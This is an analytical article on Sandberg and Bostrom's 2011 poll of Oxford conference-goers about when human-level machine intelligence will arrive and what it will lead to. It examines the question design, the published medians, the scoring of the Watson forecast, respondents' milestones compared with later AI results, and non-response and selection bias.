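# Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 Machine Intelligence Survey

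## How the poll was run and what it asked

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is a twelve-page technical report on a poll about the future of artificial intelligence. On 16 January 2011, they asked people at a conference in Oxford when machines would reach human level at mental work, who would build the first such machine, and how good or bad the outcome would be. They got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41%. The main result was a median estimate of 2050 for the year by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing.

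A poll of 35 conference-goers would normally be forgotten, but this one is still cited, partly because few others of its kind are as old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, lists it second among earlier expert surveys, after one from 2009. The research group AI Impacts, which collects expert views on AI, has a page on it, *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014). Later surveys also kept the format of Sandberg and Bostrom's main question, which makes it tempting to compare the results.

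Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. Sandberg was one of his first hires. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Sandberg was particularly interested in whole brain emulation, which means making a machine intelligence by copying the structure of a particular brain in software. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

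### The conference

The Winter Intelligence Conference ran from Friday 14 to Monday 17 January 2011 at two Oxford colleges, St Catherine's and Jesus. The institute's page *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* described a meeting of experts and students that bridged philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. Forecasting was only a small part of the meeting, and the advertised questions included what holds our experiences together and what forms intelligence can take. Still, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) calls it the institute's first conference explicitly focused on AI. AI Impacts uses the name "Winter Intelligence AGI impacts conference", which seems to conflate the event with AGI Impacts, a successor the institute held after the December 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence.

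The conference talks covered several fields. The philosopher Bryce Huebner argued that a group needs the right internal architecture to be intelligent, and that simply adding people together is not enough. The economist Garett Jones discussed why high cognitive ability seems to benefit a person's society more than the person. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber spoke on the Saturday. *January 2011 Oxford intelligence conference videos online*, a notice on the forum LessWrong, gives the title of his talk as "Universal AI & Formal Theory of Fun". Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, also spoke.

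One session covered the future of machine intelligence, which was also the subject of the poll. Matthew Blaschko and Ben Kuipers described the state of machine perception and learning, and Moshe Looks of Google explained how enormous data sets might produce a statistical kind of intelligence unlike the traditional picture of AI. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, discussed the foresight that safe AI would require. Bostrom's talk at the conference was titled "Superintelligence: The Control Problem", and Yudkowsky presented the paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*.

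Sandberg and Bostrom give the day of the poll but not the hour, so it is unknown whether people filled in the form before or after that session. The order could matter, because someone who had just heard a talk on the control problem may well give a higher figure for catastrophe. Few respondents can have answered without some recent exposure to the subject in any case, since the 16th was the third day of the conference and the organisers circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk, at some point during the event.

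### The definition

The form was titled "Informal poll on machine intelligence". In a short preamble, the pollsters promised respondents anonymity and said that the institute would publish the compiled statistics. One of the pollsters was also the event's host and a speaker, and anonymity let guests disagree with him without repercussions. It also means that nobody can go back to the same people years later and ask whether they have changed their minds.

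Before the first question, the survey defined a human-level machine intelligence as one that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", expressly including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

This definition depends only on what the machine can do. It leaves aside whether the machine is conscious and how it works inside, which the philosophers and engineers polled were unlikely to agree on. A copied brain and a program written from scratch could both qualify. Requiring the three named abilities rules out a chess program or any other system that excels at only one thing.

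The word "substitute" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which humans the machine must replace. A machine as good as an average scientist could replace many scientists but none of the best ones, and respondents had to pick their own standard. They also had to decide which tasks "virtually all" left out. Unlike some later surveys, Sandberg and Bostrom's set no limit on cost or speed, so a machine that needed a warehouse of processors and took a week to do a simple task would count. The definition doesn't cover physical work. Respondents who gave the same year may therefore have had quite different machines in mind, and some who gave years decades apart may have disagreed only about what "substitute" meant.

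### Three dates instead of one

Question 1 had three boxes, where respondents wrote the years by which they thought human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being developed.

If the survey had asked for only one year, respondents would have had to guess whether Sandberg and Bostrom wanted the most likely year for human-level machine intelligence, the year by which it had even odds of arriving, or the year by which it was nearly certain. Those years can be far apart. A single year also wouldn't show how unsure the respondent was.

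A hypothetical respondent might answer 2025, 2045 and 2110. These dates divide the future into four periods, and subtracting the cumulative probabilities attached to them gives the probability that human-level machine intelligence arrives in each period.

| Period | Probability that the machine arrives in it | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2025 | 10% | 14 years | 0.7% |
| 2025 to 2045 | 40% | 20 years | 2.0% |
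| 2045 to 2110 | 40% | 65 years | 0.6% |
| After 2110, or never | 10% | open | – |

The last column roughly sketches a probability distribution, which the single date 2045 could not do. This respondent thinks arrival is most likely, year for year, between 2025 and 2045, but allows for a long delay, since the 90% date is 65 years after the 50% date while the 10% date is only 20 years before it.

The three dates give only a rough picture of a respondent's forecast, because they don't show how the probability changes between them. Suppose someone gives human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2045. Their probability for 2035 would be 30% if it rises evenly between those dates, but it might be 15% if they expect little to happen until the early 2040s. The 90% date is the least reliable of the three, since it may require a judgement about the next century.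 Sandberg and Bostrom noted that respondents typically rounded to the decade, which suggests that their estimates were no more precise than that.

The wording of the question can also affect the answers. Sandberg and Bostrom fixed the probabilities and asked for years. A poll can instead fix the years and ask for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"), and a consistent forecaster's answers would imply the same probability curve either way. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tried both wordings on randomly chosen groups, using their own definition of high-level machine intelligence. The 50% date was 17 years away when they fixed the probabilities and 34 years away when they fixed the years. They had found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The 2011 poll therefore used the wording that tends to produce earlier dates, though the size of the effect among its respondents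 is unknown.

Sandberg and Bostrom reported the median and quartiles separately for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. This was simpler than the method of Grace and colleagues, who fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The quartiles are the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way along, so about half of all answers lie between them. If seven people give 50% dates of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050, 2070, 2100 and 3000, the median is 2050 and the quartiles are 2035 and 2100. The ordinary average is 2189, later than six of the seven answers, because one person wrote 3000. Extreme answers like that have little effect on the median, so it suits a question where some people think in decades and others in millennia. The medians of the three sets of dates may come from three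 different people, so together they need not match any one person's view.

### The condition and the word "never"

Question 1 opened with the condition "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Without it, a late date could have meant either that the respondent thought AI research was hard or that they expected a nuclear war. The second reading was plausible because the conference was run by an institute that studied threats to human survival.

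Readers easily forget that the forecasts are conditional on no global catastrophe halting progress. Suppose a respondent gives 2050 as the 50% date but also sees a 20% chance that a catastrophe stops research before 2050 and before any such machine exists. The unconditional chance of having the machine by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The condition covers only global catastrophes, so respondents were supposed to allow for lesser setbacks such as a long recession, a funding shortage or a legal ban. It is hard to say whether they did. Grace and colleagues used a broader condition, that science continues "without major negative disruption", which also excludes some of those setbacks.

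Respondents could also write "never". Without that option, someone who thought the whole idea impossible would have had to invent a year in the far future or leave the boxes empty and be missing from the results. Respondents could also use "never" for only some of their answers. Someone who wrote 2060, 2200 and "never" was saying that the probability would reach 50% by 2200 but would never reach 90%.

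Respondents probably did not all understand when to enter "never". The form invited that answer from those who believed the milestone would never be reached, which sounds like a settled conviction. But someone who put the eventual chance at 70% would also have to enter "never" in the third box, which asked for the year the chance reached 90%. Because "never" is not a number, it can't be included in an average. An analyst calculating a median can either place it after every year or leave it out, and the choice may change the result.

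### The other seven questions

Question 2 was about who would first develop human-level machine intelligence. Respondents wrote a probability for each of six types of developer: industry, academia, military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open source project, and "other". They were to assume that the development was possible, so even a sceptic could answer. The categories overlap. One participant pointed out that military and government AI draws on industry and academia, and the form had no rule for classifying a university laboratory working on an army contract.

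Question 3 concerned the "ultimate consequences" of human-level "(and beyond human-level)" machine intelligence. Respondents again spread probabilities over boxes, this time five, marked "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Asking for probabilities was a sound choice, because on an ordinary scale from good to bad, someone torn between the two extremes would have to tick the same middle box as someone who expects little to change.

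The lowest box is harder to defend because its label joined "existential catastrophe" to "extremely bad" with a slash. In the institute's usage, an existential catastrophe is one in which humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential, but the form did not define the term. Respondents could also choose the box for disasters from which people recover, so the answers do not give a probability of extinction. The top box had no equally concrete counterpart. Sandberg and Bostrom shortened the label to "extremely bad" when they presented the results, so readers have to check the form at the back of the report to learn that it mentioned existential catastrophe. The scale also treated its five outcomes as exclusive, whereas one participant thought that great benefits might come together with an extraordinary need for control. The form did not specify a date for "ultimate" outcomes.

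For question 4, respondents had four blank lines to name a milestone that would make them expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Free text brings out ideas that the pollsters would not have listed, and a good answer gives later readers something to watch for. But free-text answers are hard to count, and "expect" could mean anything from slightly more likely than not to practically certain.

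Question 5 was about how closely the first such machine would resemble the human brain. The choices were whole brain emulation, a design substantially inspired by biology, and something completely artificial, related to the brain as planes are to birds. Sandberg and Bostrom had published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, which may explain why it had its own category. This time respondents circled one option, which loses information about how confident they were. A respondent who leans 40% towards emulation and 30% towards each alternative gives the same answer as one who is certain of emulation.

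Two questions were about the respondents themselves. Question 6 asked them to write in their main field of work. Question 7 asked how much they had thought about these issues before the conference, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "major research focus". The answers to question 7 measure self-reported attention and indicate little about forecasting skill. The instruction to circle "the most likely option" is odd for a question about people's own past. It matches question 5 word for word and was presumably carried over from there.

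For the last question, respondents gave the percentage chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat the greatest human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* a month later, in a contest scheduled for 14 to 16 February 2011. This was the only forecast on the form with a fixed date for learning the answer. It is a weak test of the forecasters, though, because a single match cannot show whether 60% or 90% was the better estimate, and skill at predicting how one quiz-playing system will do in a month may have little to do with skill at predicting the state of AI in 2050.

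## What the respondents answered and how to read the figures

### The dates

Sandberg and Bostrom published five figures for each of the three dates. The column of latest answers leaves out people who wrote "never".

| | Earliest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% date | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
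| 90% date | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The respondents agreed much more closely on the 10% date than on the 50% and 90% dates. The middle half of the answers spans 10 years for the 10% date, 40 years for the 50% date and 150 years for the 90% date.

The year 2050 alone does not show how uncertain the respondents were. The first quartile for the 90% date was 2100, so about three-quarters of them thought there was at least a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would still not exist in 2100.

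As of December 2026, none of the 50% dates has passed, since the earliest is 2030. About a quarter of the 10% dates had passed by the end of 2020. This is only weak evidence against those forecasts, because someone who gives a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2020 also gives a 90% chance that it won't arrive by then.

Many readers know the survey through AI Impacts, whose summary mistakenly gives the first quartile for the 10% date as 2015 instead of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2020. Since 2015 is the earliest answer, someone probably copied the wrong number. The other eight quartile and median figures match. The error implies that about nine respondents saw a 10% chance by 2015, when it may have been only one.

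### Counting the people who wrote "never"

Two of the 35 respondents implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible. Three more implied that its eventual probability was between 50% and 90%, presumably by writing years in the first two boxes and "never" in the third.

It is unclear whether the published medians include the five people who answered "never". Sandberg and Bostrom introduce the dates as those of "the remaining responses", which suggests that they excluded these five and counted the other 30. But they also call the latest year the maximum "besides 'Never'", which suggests that the "never" answers were still included.

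Counting the two people who thought human-level machine intelligence impossible makes little difference to the median 50% date. Assuming that all 35 people answered, 33 gave a year, and the median is the 17th answer in order of date. Adding the other two at the end of the list makes it the 18th. Since most people rounded to the decade, the 18th answer may well have been 2050, the same as the 17th. The 10% median also moves by one answer, and it can't go past the third quartile of 2030.

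The 90% date is more sensitive to how the five people are treated, because all of them count as "never" there. The other 30 gave a year, so the median without the five is halfway between the 15th and 16th answers. With the five placed last, the median is the 18th of 35 answers. If the published median of 2150 left them out, the 18th answer is somewhere between 2150 and the published third quartile of 2250, which is about the 23rd answer. If the published median already included them, it stays at 2150. The third quartile could move further, from the 23rd answer to the 27th. Only three people gave a later year than the 27th answer, so the new third quartile could be centuries after 2250.

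Sandberg and Bostrom may also have dropped all five people from every row, including the three who did give a 50% date. One hint is the 10% median of 2028, an unusual figure for people who like round numbers. With an odd number of answers, the median is always a year that somebody wrote down. With an even number, such as 30, it is the midpoint of two answers, and the midpoint of 2025 and 2030 rounds to 2028. If there were 30 answers, the published 50% median lies halfway between the 15th and 16th. Restoring all five people could move it as late as the 18th of those answers, but no earlier than the 15th, because the two who thought the machine impossible go at the end. The median would still be no later than 2080.

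### Consequences

On average, respondents put more probability on "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes than on the three options in between. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes, which suggests that the average does not simply reflect a split between optimists and pessimists.

Two invented groups of ten people show why the average can't settle the matter.

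| Percentage given to each outcome | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group: five optimists | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Divided group: five pessimists | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Divided group: average | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Uncertain group: all ten people | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 30 |

Both groups have the same average. In the divided group, half the people see no chance of catastrophe and the other half think it is the most likely result, so they would probably disagree about whether to build the machine. Everyone in the uncertain group sees the machine as a gamble with very high stakes, and they could all agree that improving the odds is very valuable.

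Distinguishing the two patterns requires the individual forms. Sandberg and Bostrom had these, and by their account the respondents were mostly like the uncertain group. In the blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg, writing as Anders3 (2011), likewise said that participants often gave significant probability to both very good and very bad outcomes. However, neither "many" nor "often" is a count, and Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote of "great disagreement" about the consequences, so some respondents may have been firm optimists or pessimists.

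Sandberg and Bostrom published the averages only as a chart, so any exact average probability quoted for an "extremely bad" outcome is an estimate read from that chart.

### Developers and likeness to the brain

Respondents thought that industry, academia and the military or government were the most likely to build the first human-level machine intelligence. They generally gave lower probabilities to small groups, open source projects and other developers. The differences among the top three were not statistically significant, so the poll supports a forecast that a large organisation will get there first, but not a forecast of which kind. Under "other", respondents suggested the finance industry and a program built for a narrow task that accidentally developed general intelligence.

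Thirty-two people answered the question about likeness to the brain. Eight chose whole brain emulation, 12 chose a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose something completely artificial. If the three options were equally popular, a chi-squared test gives about a 60% chance of a split at least this uneven. Sandberg and Bostrom also concluded that they could not distinguish the result from an even split.

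### Watson

The median respondent gave IBM's Watson a 64.5% chance of beating the *Jeopardy* champions, which it went on to do. The mean was 60.32%, and individual answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

Three days before the poll, the Associated Press (2011) reported that Watson had won a practice round against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the champions it also faced in the real contest, so the respondents could have known it was playing well. One respondent wrote that Watson had already won. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this person had confused the contest with a training match. But the answer may have been right by accident, because the real contest may have been over by the day of the poll. According to CIO Insight's *Watson Jeopardy Showdown Day 1*, the producers taped it in January and kept the result secret until the February broadcasts.

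A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. The median forecast scored (1 − 0.645)², or 0.126, and the mean forecast scored 0.157. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The most confident respondent scored 0.01 and the least confident 0.49.

The median forecast thus did about twice as well as a coin toss, but that is weak evidence of skill. If Watson had lost, the same forecast would have scored 0.416, much worse than a coin toss. And someone who knew nothing about computers but was certain Watson would win would have had a perfect score. One measure of the evidence is the ratio of the probabilities given to Watson's win, which were 64.5% for the median respondent and 50% for a coin toss, a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1.

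### The milestones

Sandberg and Bostrom listed 24 answers to the question about milestones, including two from people who could not name one with confidence. Nine answers mentioned matching or emulating an animal, such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey. Other answers included an AI with the abilities of a toddler and one that could do AI research as well as a human.

One respondent wrote that the milestone was "already passed", reasoning that otherwise nobody would have funded such a conference. The answer may have been a joke, but if it was serious, the respondent wrongly predicted human-level machine intelligence by January 2016.

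Three of the other milestones are specific enough to check against actual events: passing the Turing test, winning an Oxford-style debate, and matching the best human mathematicians.

Two respondents mentioned the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its three-party version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. One respondent would have accepted either a pass or the emulation of a primate's brain, while the other also wanted evidence of logical and creative thinking. Neither gave rules for what counts as a pass.

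The rules of the Turing test matter a great deal. In 2014, the organisers of one event announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. Anyone who believed them should have expected human-level machine intelligence by 2019. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the organisers mistook one of Turing's predictions for the pass mark.

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, have a much better case. They first released their results in March 2025 and published them in a journal in May 2026. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges in five-minute games picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human 73% of the time. The model had instructions to play a particular character, and without them the figure fell to 36%. Jones and Bergen later ran 15-minute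 games with GPT-5, which judges identified correctly only 41% of the time.

Temtsin and colleagues think it premature to say that any model has passed. They ran 37 games without a time limit, and only one judge mistook the machine for the human. But they used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5, so the time limit may not explain the difference.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit, and they used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. In May 2026, their judges played 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many had taken colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, when it usually came from the model. The model passed if judges did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin, which is an easier standard to meet in a small study. With 36 games, the result is compatible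 with judges being right anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of the time. Still, a model that half the judges fail to spot in half an hour or more has passed by any ordinary standard. The milestone therefore dates from March 2025, or from May 2026 if the games must have no time limit.

**An Oxford-style debate.** Two sides argue for and against a motion, and the listeners decide who won. IBM's Project Debater, a machine built for debating, lost such a contest in 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that the audience preferred the champion debater Harish Natarajan after a 25-minute debate on pre-school subsidies.

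Machines have since started winning debates against people. In *This House Debates AI*, presented in May 2026, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues entered Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model had a win rate of 51.2% and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors. The respondent's milestone required only a win, so it has been met, unless "Oxford union-style" meant a speech to a live audience.

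Newer models have beaten stronger opponents in a different format. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, try to change people's minds about policy in one-to-one text chats. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Speakers in a debating chamber all get the same few minutes, so the result under those limits may better indicate how such a model would do there.

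One respondent named as a milestone AI mathematicians "as good as the best human mathematicians". AI had not reached that level in April 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) judged some AI results worth publishing in professional journals but none a world-beating breakthrough. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, though human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

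The clearest date is 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away.

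Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. By November 2026, AI had reached the level of the best humans at proving theorems, which is how mathematicians mostly judge one another. Someone could still require an AI to choose its own problems and work without a human partner before agreeing that it had overtaken humans.

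Adding five years to each date shows when the respondents' claims fall due.

| Milestone | Met | Human-level machine intelligence expected by |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, five-minute games | March 2025 | March 2030 |
| Turing test, no time limit | May 2026 | May 2031 |
| Oxford-style debate, in writing | May 2026 | May 2031 |
| AI mathematicians equal to the best humans | November 2026 | November 2031 |

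These deadlines are much earlier than most of the answers to the first question. A respondent who gave 2050 as the 50% date and expected the machine within five years of a milestone should have expected that milestone in about 2045, roughly 20 years after the three milestones arrived. The people who named these three may have expected them sooner than most respondents did, but readers cannot check this because Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish each person's dates next to their milestone.

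If the five-year claims are right, human-level machine intelligence will exist by the end of 2031, earlier than at least three-quarters of the respondents' 50% dates. Otherwise, the respondents overestimated how much else a machine must be able to do before it can pass for a person, win a debate or prove a great theorem.

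## What the sample can and cannot support

Sandberg and Bostrom called the people they polled an "already self-selected group" and advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". They also warned that there were few replies, that visiting groups presumably had correlated views, and that the survey design was simple. Sandberg, posting as Anders3, wrote on his blog that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular".

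These problems differ in size and direction, and they have different remedies. For example, polling more people at the same conference would have reduced the effect of chance, but the people there would still have selected themselves.

### Chance

If the 33 people who gave a 50% date were a random sample of a larger population, each had an even chance of giving a date earlier than that population's median. The number who did so would follow the same distribution as the number of heads in 33 coin tosses, which is between 11 and 22 about 96.5% of the time. The population's median would therefore lie between the 11th and 23rd earliest answers with about 96.5% confidence. *Confidence interval for quantiles and percentiles* derives this method from the binomial distribution. The method works however widely the answers are spread, which is useful here because one answer was the year 3050.

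Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish the answers in order, but the first quartile, 2040, falls at about the 8th or 9th answer and the third, 2080, at about the 25th. The confidence interval for the median therefore lies between those dates, so chance alone could have moved the median of 2050 up to ten years earlier or 30 years later.

The 33 respondents chose to come to the conference in Oxford and then chose to fill in the form, so they were not a random sample of AI researchers, or even of the people at the conference.

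The coin-toss calculation also assumes that people answered independently, which is doubtful if colleagues came together. In an extreme case, if the 33 came in groups of three and each group shared one opinion, there would be only 11 separate opinions. An interval with at least 95% confidence would then run from the 2nd opinion to the 10th. It would leave out only the three earliest and three latest answers, so it would probably be wider than 2040 to 2080.

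### The people who did not answer

If the 35 replies came from 41% of the group, the group had about 85 people, and about 50 did not answer. The survey's results have non-response bias if those 50 held different views from the 35 who answered.

Fifty of the 85 people at the conference did not respond. If they had all given the same answer, whether 2012 or "never", that answer would have been the median. The replies alone therefore put no useful limit on the median for the whole conference.

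Economists call limits of this kind worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the missing answers, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. They narrow the possible range of a median only when more than half the group replies. If 51 of the 85 had answered, the median for the whole group would have fallen between the 9th and 43rd earliest of those 51 answers, whatever the other 34 would have said.

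At least 15 of the 35 respondents gave 2050 or earlier as their 50% date, so more than one in six conference attendees held that view, whatever the other attendees thought.

The non-respondents surely did not all agree, so the real error must be smaller than the worst case. AI Impacts describes the 41% response rate as "limiting response bias", which is partly right. A higher response rate reduces the error from any given gap between respondents and non-respondents, but it doesn't reveal how big the gap is. For an average, the error is the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the gap between the two groups' averages. The respondents' mean score for prior interest in the subject was 3.75 out of 5. If the non-respondents would have averaged 2.75, the poll overstated the whole group's interest by 0.59 points. With a 10% response rate, the same gap would have caused an error of 0.9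 points.

Survey researchers have found that response rates are a poor guide to bias. *A Comparison of Strategies for Recruiting Teachers Into Survey Panels* cites a meta-analysis by Groves and Peytcheva that reached this conclusion, and Rybak and Scrivner (2023), in *Survey mode and nonresponse bias*, call the simple response rate a "feeble measure of study quality". The 59% nonresponse rate therefore does not prove that the 2011 survey's results are biased. *Survey sampling design in wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study* notes that a low response rate does not necessarily distort results, although a high one lowers the risk.

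A more direct check is to ask the non-respondents again. This was hardly possible in 2011, because the anonymous paper forms didn't show who had answered. Bostrom tried it in his next survey, with the philosopher Vincent Müller. They chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Eleven of them had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 17 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI.

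Müller and Bostrom contacted 28 non-respondents again, and only three replied. On average, the two highly cited authors gave a 50% date 25 years earlier than their group's median. The person from the philosophy conference gave one 55 years later than that group's median, though earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found "no support" for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The 25 people who still did not reply may also have been more hostile to the survey than the three who did.

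Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, declined to take part, writing that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI, and that even drawing up the questions was a waste of time.

Someone with Dreyfus's opinions would presumably have given a very late date or "never". If people at the 2011 conference refused to take part for the same reason, the published median is too early. The option to write "never" would not have corrected this, since only sceptics who filled in the form could use it.

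### Who came to Oxford

Self-selection could have distorted the results even if everyone at the conference had answered. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives a general reason to expect experts' dates to be too early. People's forecasts depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their optimism. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, so AI researchers should give earlier dates than randomly chosen people who knew the same facts. The effect should be stronger for researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who work directly towards machines with broad abilities and presumably think these are feasible fairly soon.

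AI Impacts tested this on the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions. For each prediction, it used roughly the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Median year | Number of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 13 |
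| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 2031 | 6 |
| Others | 2101 | 6 |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the median of 2101 comes from only six predictions. AI Impacts also concedes that expertise could explain the gaps. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know something other people don't.

AI Impacts suggests that the bias is probably no larger than the gaps in predicted dates, which are about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. This limit is doubtful, because AI Impacts accepts that expertise could move dates either way. If knowing the technical difficulties makes researchers more cautious, that offsets some of their optimism, and the bias is larger than the gap.

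A 2018 survey measured the difference between conferences more directly. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, put the same questions to people at two general AI conferences and at one on human-level AI. They asked about five levels of automation and controlled for respondents' jobs, regions and gender. People at the human-level AI conference expected each level to arrive in roughly a third to a half fewer years. Four of the five differences were clearly significant, but the smallest could have been chance (p = 0.06).

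The median estimate in the 2011 survey was 39 years away. If that audience was as strongly selected as the one at the human-level AI conference, general AI researchers would have given a median of 57 to 85 years, or about 2068 to 2096.

The 2011 audience was probably less strongly selected than that. AI Impacts expects the survey's dates to be early because the conference reportedly focused on "artificial intelligence and the impacts it will have on the world", but it seems to have confused this conference with the institute's December 2012 one, which fits that description better. Logic List's *AGI-12 / AGI-Impact* describes the 2012 event as a technical meeting on AGI followed by one on its risks, benefits and effects on society. According to Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence*, one question for the second meeting was what impacts AGI would have on the world.

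The January 2011 conference had a much broader programme, and a philosopher interested in consciousness or group intelligence could have attended without any view on when machines would reach human level. The sample probably still over-represents people who expect early dates, but AI Impacts' argument for this is weaker when the two conferences are considered separately.

Selection bias may have affected the question about consequences more. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey* called the institute "a bit of a doom-mongering organisation" and complained that its surveys sampled "friends and associates". The tone is unfair, but people worried about catastrophe did have a reason to attend a conference run by an institute that studied it. The average probability for "extremely bad" outcomes may therefore be higher than AI researchers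 in general would have given, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Fields and correlations

Fewer than a quarter of the respondents worked directly on the technology they were forecasting. Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from business or other academic fields, including physics, literature and sustainable development.

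Most respondents had at least thought about the subject before. Their mean prior interest was 3.75, close to the fourth step, "minor research focus / sustained study". AI Impacts describes the respondents as roughly evenly divided among the top three steps. An exactly even division would give a mean of 4, so the answers must have been somewhat lower overall.

Sandberg and Bostrom checked whether people from different fields gave different answers. They used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the spread within each group. They reported no significant differences between fields on who would develop human-level machine intelligence, what the outcome would be, how closely the machine would resemble the brain, respondents' expertise, or Watson's chances.

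The published tests for group differences do not include the dates. Sandberg and Bostrom may have tested them without reporting the result, or skipped them because answers such as 3050 and "never" do not suit the method. Sandberg, writing as Anders3, later made the broader claim that there were "no real group differences" in the answers. AI Impacts cites the poll as a sign that computer scientists and other academics hold similar views, but the published tests do not show that they agreed about timing.

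Even on the questions that Sandberg and Bostrom tested, the groups were too small to show agreement. The median philosopher gave Watson a 50% chance of winning and the median respondent from general academia and business gave it 70%, but this difference was not statistically significant. A test comparing groups of six and eight people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if their averages are at least about 1.6 standard deviations apart.

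Sandberg and Bostrom also calculated the correlation between every pair of variables. With so many pairs, some would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs. They reported 120 pairs for their 17 variables, but 120 is the number for 16 variables, and 17 variables make 136 pairs (17 × 16 ÷ 2).

Three correlations passed the corrected test: 0.64, 0.66 and 0.8. The counting error probably doesn't affect them, because if all 35 people answered the relevant questions, the threshold for passing was about 0.56 with 120 pairs and about 0.57 with 136.

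People who gave later 10% dates tended to think a neutral outcome more likely, with a correlation of 0.8. They may have thought that society would have time to adapt, or they may have been sceptical about both the speed and the importance of AI. A single respondent could have strengthened the correlation a great deal, since the latest 10% date was 2080 while about three-quarters of the answers were 2030 or earlier.

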